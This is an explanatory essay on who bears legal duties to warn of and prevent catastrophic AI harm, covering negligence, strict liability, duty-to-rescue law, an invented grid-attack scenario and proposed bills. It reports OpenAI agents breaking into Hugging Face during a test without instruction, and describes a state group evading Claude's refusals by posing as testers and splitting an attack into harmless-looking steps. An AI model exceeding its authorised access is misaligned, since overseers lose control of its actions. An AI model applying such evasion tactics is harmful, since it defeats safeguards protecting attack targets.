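# Who should be obliged to warn of and prevent catastrophic AI harm: developers, deployers, governments and the public

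## What an obligation to act is, and who could hold it

Catastrophic AI harm is harm caused by an artificial intelligence system, or by someone using one, on the scale of mass deaths, disabled critical infrastructure or losses of a billion dollars or more. Each law and study sets its own threshold. A person might use an AI system to attack a power station, or a system might do damage that nobody asked for. In either case, many people may have been able to foresee or reduce the danger. Lawyers and philosophers study which of them must act and what they must do. They were debating older forms of this question, such as whether a passer-by must save a drowning stranger, long before AI existed.

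An obligation to act is more than a good reason to act, because others may fairly blame a party that fails to meet it. If the law backs the obligation, they may also sue or punish that party.

### The parties

Several parties are usually involved in building, running and using an AI model. A compute provider owns data centres and rents out the chips on which models train and run. The developer trains a model and controls its design and release. A deployer puts the model into service, for example in a bank's help desk, or runs it as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Some laws call the deployer an "operator". The user gives the system instructions but did not build or deploy it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, also count chip manufacturers and fine-tuners, who retrain a finished model for a new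 purpose. One company can have several of these roles, as when a developer sells its own chatbot and so is also its deployer.

Governments and citizens are outside the chain. Governments write the rules and run the emergency services, while citizens may have no tie to the system except that it could hurt them. Employees are inside the chain and often learn of a fault before anyone else.

Developers and deployers understandably disagree about who should be responsible. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* records a discussion among industry, government and academic participants in Singapore. Developers wanted to keep their trade secrets and to sell models without being responsible for how deployers used them. Deployers wanted more information from developers and no liability for what they could not control. Users, who had less direct control over the system, tended to trust it too much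 and to feel less responsible for it.

Much of that discussion was about whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a manufacturer of components. If models are interchangeable commodities, the developer is like a raw-material supplier and answers only for their general soundness. If the developer's design choices shape how the final product behaves, and only the developer knows the flaws, it is more like a component maker, and an injured customer might bring a claim against it. The component comparison seems better for the most capable models. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that general-purpose models can be dangerous because of their underlying capabilities, whatever their intended use. Those capabilities exist before a deployer starts working with the model.

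### Four duties, and two senses of "responsible"

People who call a company "responsible for AI risk" may mean any of four duties. A duty to prevent obliges a party to make the harm less likely or less severe. A duty to warn obliges it to tell someone at risk, or an authority, about a danger it knows of. Whoever receives the warning may have a duty to act on it. If the harm occurs, someone may have a duty to pay for it.

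Thomson Reuters' *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley* (2024), a law report, concerns a road accident in England. Malcolm Tindall's widow sued the police, alleging that a motorist had stopped warning other drivers about black ice once the police arrived. The motorist and the police then left while the ice was still on the road. Shortly afterwards, another car skidded on it and collided with Tindall's, killing him. Treating the road, warning drivers, closing the road on hearing of the ice and compensating the widow are separate tasks, and different people might be obliged to do each.

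Preventing harm can also demand more than warning of it, since a company may have to give up its product, whereas a warning may take only a phone call. A duty to warn that falls on nearly everyone is therefore easier to defend than an equally broad duty to prevent.

Blame for past harm is different from responsibility for preventing future harm. Tadros (2020) writes in *Distributing Responsibility* that how fair it is to punish someone depends on her responsibility for the wrongdoing, and how fair it is to make her pay compensation depends on her responsibility for the harm. Responsibility for preventing future harm requires neither. The philosopher David Miller calls this forward-looking responsibility "remedial", and Brooks notes that on Miller's theory a nation can have to help another in need without having caused the trouble or being to blame for it. Similarly, a fire brigade has to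 put out fires it didn't start. When a developer replies that criminals, not its own staff, misused its model, it answers a charge of blame but doesn't address who should prevent the next misuse.

### Five grounds for a duty

Philosophers who study what states owe to victims of distant disasters have had to explain why one party rather than another has a duty. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins, 2016) lists several connections that can single out an agent: causing the situation, being answerable for it as an outcome of one's choices, being to blame for it, being especially able to remedy it, benefiting from it, and sharing a community with the people who suffer. Miller uses the same six and, according to Dzah's summary, gives them equal weight. Applied to AI, they reduce to three grounds (creating the risk, being able to reduce it, and profiting from it), but AI also requires two further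 grounds, knowledge and role.

Having created the risk is the most widely appealing basis for an obligation to act, because whoever creates a danger usually does so by choice. It works less well when many parties contributed to the risk, or when the creator took every reasonable care or has gone bankrupt.

Collins's list leaves out knowledge, and there is a case for doing so. Knowledge often only triggers a duty that rests on something else. A driver must brake because he is driving, but only once he sees the pedestrian or should have seen her. The case for counting knowledge separately is that sometimes the one person who knows of a danger is the only one who can warn others, and doing so is almost no burden. The objection is that if a duty begins with knowledge, people have a reason not to look. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster,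 which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Lawmakers usually respond by also holding people responsible for what they ought to have known.

If the duty is assigned by ability, it falls on whoever can do most about the danger. Norhashim's participants thought developers were often best placed to make system-wide changes after a system-wide failure. But ability alone puts no natural limit on who has the duty, because almost everyone could do a little. It also requires careful and capable parties to deal with dangers created by other people's recklessness.

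The argument from profit is that whoever gains from a risky business should not leave outsiders to bear the losses. It is a better argument for making a party pay for harm than for making it prevent harm, since an investor may profit from a business without being able to prevent the harm it causes.

Finally, a role creates a duty because someone has accepted a job and others rely on them to do it, as swimmers rely on a lifeguard. This is difficult to apply to AI because someone first has to create the role and set its limits.

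### Where the law starts

Common-law countries such as England and the United States, where judges have developed much of private law case by case, start from whether someone has created a risk. They rely mainly on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. An injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others), breached it, and so caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, so AI developers are already subject to it.

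Courts decide what counts as reasonable, not the industry. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. The judge, Learned Hand, later put this comparison into a formula. Omitting a precaution is careless when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss that accident would cause. If a blackout has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening and would cost ten billion dollars, a company should be willing to spend up to a million dollars to remove that chance. The formula is harder to apply to catastrophic AI harm because there is no accident record from which to estimate P.

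Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing and releasing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. They add that courts rarely add activities to this list, and usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's control.

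Neither form of liability applies to a bystander. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) illustrates the American rule with a pedestrian who steps into the road. The driver must take reasonable care to avoid her, but a man watching from the corner has no legal duty at all. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a Pennsylvania court held that someone who saw a co-worker drowning had no legal obligation to rescue him. English courts start from the same rule. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court distinguished "making matters worse" from "failing to confer a benefit" and said that, in general, only the first creates liability.

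Mrs Tindall lost. The court also rejected an argument that police officers, because of their status, owe a duty of care to anyone they know, or should know, is at special risk, according to Deka Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), a note from the chambers of the barristers who acted for the police. So in English negligence law, having a protective role and knowing of the danger are not enough to create a duty of care.

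39 Essex Chambers' *Case Summary* (2024) gives three exceptions for England: having special control over the source of the danger, having prevented someone else from stepping in, and having assumed responsibility for protecting the victim. American courts recognise similar exceptions, including special relationships, such as between therapist and patient, and voluntary undertakings, such as when a school supplies crossing guards and then fails to send them.

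Abraham and Kendrick doubt that the distinction between harming and failing to help can determine whether someone has a duty. A driver who fails to brake has also, in a sense, failed to act. A landlord who must consider whether poor locks expose tenants to robbery is anticipating a risk and taking precautions, just as a driver does, yet lawyers treat his duty as an exception to the rule that people need not help others. The distinction is similarly unclear when a developer releases an AI model without safeguards and a criminal misuses it. A lawyer can describe this as a careless release or as a failure to protect strangers from a criminal, and on the traditional view, the choice of description may determine whether the developer had any duty.

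#### Duties that follow from one's own earlier conduct

The exception most relevant to AI developers concerns people who created a danger without being at fault. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises US case law in volumes called Restatements, which courts may adopt. Under section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, anyone whose earlier conduct, "even though not tortious", creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm. Nora Freeman Engstrom, writing on the law-review site Jotwell, gives the example of a doctor who fitted a patient with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before its dangers were known. The doctor did nothing wrong at the time but must warn the patient once the risk becomes apparent. A driver whose car stalls in the road has a similar duty towards oncoming traffic.

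By the same reasoning, a developer that released a model with all due care and later discovered that it could guide an attack would still have a duty to act. But the rule covers only harm of a type characteristic of the conduct, so a man who takes a friend to a basketball game owes him no duty under section 39 when the friend falls down the stairs. Whether sabotage by a stranger is characteristic of releasing a general-purpose model is an open question. The section also covers only physical harm, which excludes a purely financial loss, even of billions. Even where the duty applies, the claimant must still show that the defendant acted unreasonably to establish liability.

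Courts have also rarely used it. In the 2025 paper that Engstrom reviewed, Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal found that 32 US jurisdictions had adopted the rule but that only Texas and West Virginia cited it often. Everywhere else, fewer than ten cases had relied on it, and in many cases where it plainly applied, nobody mentioned it. Anyone who bases a developer's duty on section 39 can therefore cite a widely accepted principle but few decisions that apply it.

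#### Criminal duties to help in Germany and France

German and French criminal law come much closer to treating knowledge and ability as sufficient. Under section 323c of the German Criminal Code (English translation published by juris), anyone who fails to give necessary help in an accident, common danger or emergency, when they can reasonably be expected to, faces up to a year in prison or a fine. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* describes a case that ended in fines of 2,400 to 3,600 euros. Under section 138, anyone who has credible information about certain planned crimes, including murder, and fails to warn the authorities or the person threatened in time faces up to five years in prison.

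France punishes failure to help a person in peril with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 75,000 euros, if helping would have carried no risk to the rescuer or to others. In its answer to the Assemblée nationale's *Question N° 5664* (2018), the Justice Ministry explained that courts expect a person to act and to call for help where both are necessary, but do not require the rescue to succeed. To win compensation, the victim must also prove that the inaction made his condition worse.

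The same article of the French code punishes failure to prevent certain offences. A judgment reproduced in AP-HP's *Cour de cassation, 23 octobre 2013, n°12-80793* (2013) concerns a hospital doctor who knew that staff were mistreating elderly patients. Medical secrecy barred him from reporting it to the authorities, and he had no power over the nursing staff. The courts still convicted him and gave him a ten-month suspended sentence, because he could have gone to the nursing managers and, if they did nothing, to the hospital's management.

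These laws suit an emergency close at hand, or an offence that a person could help to stop immediately. It would be hard to apply any of them to a researcher who suspects that next year's model might be dangerous.

### An invented attack on a power grid

Suppose a developer releases a model that is very good at finding flaws in industrial software, and a security firm builds it into an agent for testing clients' networks. One customer uses the agent to attack a regional grid operator and cuts power to two million people for four days in January. Several hundred die. Ten days earlier, an analyst at the security firm had noticed the customer's account probing a network he had no right to test, and had filed a note that nobody read. The national cybersecurity agency had received a tip about the flaw but had not yet reviewed it. The grid operator knew of the flaw and had postponed the repair.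 The attacker had told his flatmate what he was planning.

| Party | Created the risk | Knew | Could reduce it | Profited | Held a protective role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (user) | Yes, on purpose | Yes | Yes, by stopping | No | No |
| Developer | Supplied the capability | Of the capability, not the plan | Yes, for every customer | Yes | Only if a law creates one |
| Security firm (deployer) | Supplied the tool | Had the note on file | Yes, by closing the account | Yes | Towards its clients |
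| Compute provider | Remotely | No | Only by cutting off the service | Yes | No |
| Analyst (employee) | No | Of the probing | By pressing the alarm | Salary only | Yes, inside the firm |
| Grid operator | Left the flaw open | Of the flaw | Yes, by repairing it | Not from the AI | Yes |
| Cybersecurity agency (government) | No | Of the flaw | Yes, by passing on the tip | No | Yes |
| Flatmate (citizen) | No | Of the plan | By telephoning | No | No |

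An obligation based on creating the risk would fall first on the attacker, who was never going to prevent anything and could not pay for a blackout on this scale, and then on the developer and the security firm. One based on knowledge would fall on the analyst and the flatmate, who had built nothing. If ability were the basis, the obligation would extend to the grid operator, which is not part of the AI chain, and whose repair would also have stopped an attacker who used the same flaw without AI. If profit were the basis, it would extend to the compute provider, although the provider knew nothing. The agency would be among the first to be obliged on the basis of role, but would have no obligation on the basis of profit.

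Who should be obliged to act also depends on the duty. The flatmate is a good candidate for a duty to warn, but it would be absurd to oblige them to pay. The developer could not have warned of a plan it had never heard of, but it could have built in safeguards beforehand and could bear some of the cost afterwards.

Whether the flatmate had to report what he heard also depends on the country. Under the general American rule, he could have kept quiet. In Germany, it would depend on what he had heard. As the criminal code stood in November 2021, section 138 required people to report crimes including murder and taking part in a terrorist organisation, but not computer sabotage by a man acting alone.

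## The case for placing the duty on developers

A company can owe a duty because it created a risk, because it knows about the risk or because it can reduce it, and with AI all three grounds often apply to the same company. A frontier developer, which builds the most capable general-purpose models, chooses what a model learns from, which dangerous abilities to test for and whether to release it. A bank that pays to use the model for its help desk makes none of these choices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, makes the most sweeping version of the argument in its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template bill for US state legislatures. The bill's opening findings trace every catastrophic harm from an AI model to the people who designed, trained and released it. That leaves out the criminal who misuses a model, but the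 developer's decisions come first and affect every user.

A developer has most control when it keeps a model on its own servers and sells access. As Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it can then watch for dangerous requests, correct the model and suspend accounts. Developers also run their newest models internally, sometimes with no deployer or customer to share the duty. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Porcaro points to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. The case shows that a developer can control a danger without knowing about it, because OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible.

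### The cheapest cost avoider

The economic version of this argument comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the party that could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for it. A judge then doesn't have to work out which precautions are worthwhile, because the party that pays for accidents has a reason to find out for itself.

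Suppose a model can help attackers exploit a common flaw in industrial software. Training it to refuse such requests would cost the developer $2 million. If the 500 companies that build products on the model had to filter out the requests instead, it would cost them $50,000 each, or $25 million in total, and an attacker would only have to find one company that hadn't done so. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider under Calabresi's test, unless the harm to honest security testers who need the model's help outweighs the saving. But if only one old control system has the flaw and its owner could repair it for $20,000, the owner should do so. The test favours placing the duty on developers more strongly when the same danger could appear in many places than when there is a single weak point.

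The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary of a second model bill, argues that those best placed to prevent harm are currently the least accountable for it. Developers already owe a duty of care, so the argument holds only if negligence law is too weak to enforce that duty.

### Why negligence may be too weak

To win a negligence claim against an AI developer, a claimant must usually identify a well-established precaution that the developer skipped and prove that it would have prevented the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the standard safety training and testing before releasing a model. Someone then jailbreaks the model, bypassing its safeguards, and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers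 had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

His explanation is that courts examine how carefully someone did a thing and rarely ask whether they should have done it at all. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. For a frontier developer, that second kind of question may be the most important, because the only adequate precaution might be to delay the release. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, makes the related point that nobody yet knows how to build highly reliable frontier systems.

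In 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a compromise to California lawmakers. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm. Weil replied that the best available practice might not be good enough, and that strict liability would give a company a reason to wait for better safeguards. He would add punitive damages for near misses, because no company could pay for the largest disasters.

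Weil describes what courts usually do, but they could go further. Under Learned Hand's formula, a court could treat delaying a release as a precaution and weigh its cost against the expected harm. The tugboat case shows that following industry custom is not a complete defence. Van der Merwe and colleagues think existing law would plausibly make a developer liable for releasing a model without carefully checking how people could misuse it or installing reasonable safeguards.

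Proving carelessness is a harder problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its strict-liability bill, argues that victims cannot prove carelessness in design and training decisions made inside a developer's laboratory. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence liability, offers a partial remedy for cases where a model does something that closely resembles a crime or deliberate wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. He would let the claimant put such a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would probably help victims of a rogue agent more than victims of a criminal whose requests to the model had looked innocent.

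### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

Courts could adopt strict liability themselves by treating frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. That category goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case. John Rylands had hired contractors to build a reservoir for his mill. The water broke through disused mine shafts under the site and flooded a neighbour's mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts, but he had to pay for the damage. The judges reasoned that people who bring something onto their land keep it there at their own risk if its escape would be likely to cause harm. The House of Lords limited this rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

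American courts developed the idea into a broader rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for judges to weigh when deciding whether an activity qualifies, and it can qualify without meeting all of them.

Two of the factors are a high degree of risk and the likelihood that any harm will be great. Frontier AI easily meets the second if a model could help someone disable a power grid or make a biological weapon. The degree of risk is much less certain, because no AI system has caused a disaster on that scale. Porcaro, who wants courts or legislatures to apply the doctrine to AI, concedes that it has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, not financial loss or stolen data.

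Advocates of strict liability have their best evidence on the third factor, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). A defendant could reply that the particular accident resulted from an ordinary lapse. In a 1990 American case about a chemical leak from a railway tank car, Judge Richard Posner declined to hold the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical strictly liable, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. By the same reasoning, negligence law would be enough for a disaster that began with a badly configured test.

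The fourth factor is common usage, meaning whether many people in the community carry on the activity. Driving qualifies despite its dangers, but blasting does not, because few people do it even though many buildings depend on it. A handful of companies train frontier models, while a huge number of people use them. This factor therefore supports strict liability for developers if a court treats training and release as the relevant activity, but weighs against it if the court treats the activity as using AI. The choice matters more in states that follow the later Restatement (Third), whose test has only two parts: the activity must pose a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

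The fifth factor, whether the activity is inappropriate to its location, is useful when explosives are stored in a town but of little help with a model that can do the same damage from a data centre in any state.

The last factor is whether the dangers outweigh the activity's value to the community. Developers have a good defence here, since the same model may help doctors, programmers and scientists. Ramakrishnan warns against answering the question for AI as a whole, because fully autonomous agents might do more harm than good even if other models do not.

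Weil's comparison of AI developers to people who blast with dynamite has a further difficulty. Courts hold the blaster strictly liable, but not usually the company that sold the dynamite. A developer that sells a model looks more like the dynamite company, with the user as the blaster. Porcaro partly accepts this in a proposal that might make the company hosting a model jointly liable with the model's user. A developer is less like a seller when it keeps the model on its own servers. The doctrine may therefore apply more easily to a closed model than to one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves and allow anyone to run a copy. A court could reasonably decide either way, so a statute would be a more dependable way to hold developers liable.

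### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, published in July 2026, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable if catastrophic harm results. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design.

Catastrophic harm under the bill means at least one of the following:

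- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Under the bill, deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or accumulate over twelve months of a developer's models operating, and property damage is also totalled over twelve months. This makes the bill broader than its title suggests. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gave plausible but wrong medical advice that led to 100 deaths in a year, its developer could be strictly liable even if the chatbot had saved far more lives.

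A company counts as a frontier developer if it controls a frontier model and has conducted a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The bill prints the number in brackets so that each legislature can choose its own. In the bill, this threshold applies to the company, although the institute's summary describes it as a limit on the models covered. The definition of a frontier model depends on what the model can do, including whether it could cause a catastrophe. A developer that had passed the threshold would therefore be liable for a smaller model that met this definition, while a company that built an equally dangerous model without ever passing the threshold would be exempt. More efficient training could allow more companies to do this.

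Frontier developers that contributed to the same model would have joint and several liability, meaning that a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of them. For example, if one developer trained a model and a second gave it new abilities, a victim could collect everything from the first. The first could then recover a share from the second, based on how much each contributed to the harm. This protects victims if one company is bankrupt, but the solvent company has to cover the bankrupt one's share.

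A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that occur within five years of the release, including those involving modified versions or other copies it no longer controls. The general rule for frontier models has neither the time limit nor the foreseeability condition.

The bill would exempt everyone downstream, including deployers, companies that build the model into other products, resellers, cloud providers, toolmakers, universities and users. The exemption would not apply to a company under common control with the developer, and it would cover only claims under the bill. In the hypothetical power grid attack, the victims could still sue the security firm for negligence because nobody there read the analyst's note.

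The bill would also void contracts that require another party to cover what a frontier developer owes under it. The institute is concerned that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies that can neither test nor repair the model. But the clause is too broad, because it covers any such promise by someone other than a frontier developer, including liability insurance. Read literally, it would void the policies that might pay the victims. This is presumably an oversight, and a legislature should correct it.

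Federal law might prevent states from enacting the bill. Grande (2026), in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, reported on a draft federal bill from House members that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

### Developers' own warnings as evidence

In a negligence case, a developer may argue that it could not have foreseen what a criminal would do with its model. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts now tend to find that someone else's misuse ends a defendant's liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Developers' public warnings make this defence harder to argue. In 2023, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

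Anthropic's S-1, the registration document for its share offering, is more specific. It names cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as possible misuses, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also mentions that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to infiltrate about 30 targets. The document warns of unintended harm too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage about systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". After such statements, Anthropic would struggle to persuade a jury that a cyberattack using Claude was unforeseeable.

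Showing that a developer foresaw a danger would not be enough for a victim to win, because the developer could reply that it took every reasonable precaution. Companies must describe risks to investors, so Anthropic's IPO filing is not an admission of carelessness. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, noted that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a great many risks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and had played down the danger.

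Some of the warnings could help the defence. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities that may only come to light after deployment, as Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. A defendant might cite this to show that nobody could have predicted a particular capability. The claimant would answer that the company knew surprises were likely and released the model anyway. The claimant seems to have the better argument, since courts generally require the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not every detail of how it happened. But judges have discretion, and some have protected gun manufacturers from liability for plainly foreseeable misuse because they thought such liability would be bad for society.

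### Objections and replies

#### Harm depends on use

A model that teaches programming well will teach some future hackers. Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that the model's developer should have to pay whenever one of them robs a cryptocurrency wallet, or should automatically have to pay when a university carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient. Because general-purpose models have so many uses, their developers find it harder to foresee misuse and to buy insurance against it. But Ramakrishnan also rejects the view, held by some in the industry, that developers should have no liability for misuse.

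His deeper objection is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model would bring society benefits worth $100 million, earn its developer $20 million and, despite reasonable care, cause an expected $30 million of harm. Society would gain $70 million, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $10 million and would not release the model. Under negligence, the developer would not be liable because it had taken reasonable care, so it would release the model and keep its $20 million. But negligence can also encourage releases that harm society overall. If the expected harm were $150 million, the developer would still earn $20 million by releasing the model, and society would lose $50 million.

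Weil argues that liability would not keep a model off the market if it were worth its risks, because customers would pay enough to cover them. This accounts for benefits to customers but not to people who pay nothing, such as those who avoid an infection because someone else was vaccinated. Ramakrishnan notes that liability has probably driven some valuable vaccines off the market. This objection is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes than against strict liability for every injury. The Future of Life Institute could answer much of it by counting only harm from a single event or closely connected events, which would leave scattered harms over a year under negligence law.

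#### Open release would suffer

Published weights let independent researchers study how a model works internally, which they generally cannot do if the developer only sells access. They also reduce the market power of the largest companies. Developers often give the weights away, so they receive only a small part of these benefits, and five years of strict liability could easily outweigh that part. Supporters of the bill can reply that a developer can no longer monitor or correct a model once it publishes the weights, and that malicious users can easily remove the safety training. A developer could avoid much of the liability by first giving the weights to trusted researchers, which Ramakrishnan describes as an intermediate form of release. This would preserve much of the research benefit but less of the benefit to competition.

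#### Small developers would leave

The bill would exempt most small companies because few could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. A large developer could not avoid the bill by moving to another state, since it applies if the harm reaches a resident or if people in the state can use the model. Moving abroad might work, because, as Weil acknowledges, victims may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with no substantial assets in their country. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments.

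#### Liability punishes candour

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating dangers and disclosing what they find, although society depends on them to do both. Strict liability partly solves this problem, because a company has to pay for the harm its model causes even if it avoided looking for the danger. But internal test results could still help a victim prove that the model caused the harm, and under the Future of Life Institute's bill they could help show that harm from published weights was foreseeable.

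An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers from liability for disasters on a similar scale if they published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). This seems a poor exchange for victims, who could lose their claim against a careless but not reckless developer in return for reports it wrote about itself. Ramakrishnan would leave developers liable for negligence and have government bodies or independent experts check whether developers were investigating and reducing the risks.

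## The case for placing the duty on deployers and users

A frontier developer makes decisions that affect every user, but it doesn't choose what any of them does with the model. In the invented attack on a power grid, the model found flaws in industrial software, which is a service honest security testers pay for. The search was criminal only because the customer had no right to test that network. The customer knew this from the start, and the security firm could have discovered it, since it knew who its customers were and could have asked for proof of permission.

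One reason to put the main duty on deployers and users is that a general-purpose model does harm only in some particular use, and the deployer is usually closer to that use than the developer. Another is that a person who misuses a model on purpose seems more to blame than the companies that supplied it.

### Regulating uses rather than models

In 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, in his newsletter, *The Batch*. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor makers were held responsible for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak for most purposes. Ng wanted legislators to regulate applications instead. IBM's Christina Montgomery had proposed a similar approach to a US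 Senate subcommittee in 2023, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the argument a more technical basis in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A phishing email may contain the same words as a marketing email. The criminal part is the web page behind the link, and the model that wrote the text has no access to that page. A developer could train its model to refuse all such requests, but refusing them would block a lot of honest business. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email filters.

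A Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Anthropic's coding tool in September 2025 provides some support for this view. According to Anthropic, the group told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing and split the attack into steps that looked harmless on their own. Claude's training to refuse such work failed because Claude had false information about the use. Anthropic caught the group by monitoring activity on the group's accounts. But there was no separate deployer, so the company that saw the use was also the developer.

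Norhashim also records a comparison between developers and universities, which aren't held responsible for what their graduates do. But a victim can't sue a model as they could a graduate, so some person or company has to be responsible for what the model does.

The argument for regulating uses is weakest where one misuse could be irreversible. Nobody can recall a released pathogen the way a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment. If few honest users need a capability and a single misuse could kill thousands, removing it from the model sacrifices little and protects against every deployer's mistakes. Published weights weaken the argument further, because a criminal who runs his own copy is also the deployer who is supposed to prevent the misuse.

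### What users and deployers already owe

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece in a conservative outlet, compares making AI companies liable for hacking with making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers drove away in one of its cars. American criminal law already holds the deliberate hacker responsible, as this comparison suggests it should. Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) explains that someone who sends software to break into a computer can face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, just like someone who types the commands.

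The comparison with a robber is less helpful when no person directed the crime. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Prosecutors would have to prove that a defendant knew, when it acted, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the US Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not look to a charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thought that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance. Bailey's reading seems safer, because a company can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that a particular agent is about to. OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so the case does not show which role should carry the duty.

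Victims can sue a deployer more easily than prosecutors can charge one. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, explains that American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a company can't escape liability by claiming that its agent acted alone. In 2024, Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its wrong answer to a customer, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the answer. That dispute was between a company and its own customer, so it offers little guidance on a deployer's liability when its customer attacks a stranger. The stranger would probably have to prove negligence.

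### When warning the next firm is enough

Product liability law offers a way to decide how much a developer can leave to the deployer. American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product, but Dickinson Wright notes that in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward.

A manufacturer must warn of a foreseeable risk if a reasonable warning would reduce it and the product is not reasonably safe without one. It need not warn of obvious dangers, such as the sharpness of a knife. The AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate's *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), would apply this rule to AI developers under federal law. Courts would judge whether a danger was obvious by what an ordinary user knows, and would presume that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. Senators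 Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025. In April 2026 it was still in the Judiciary Committee with no vote scheduled, according to ModernAction's *AI LEAD Act*.

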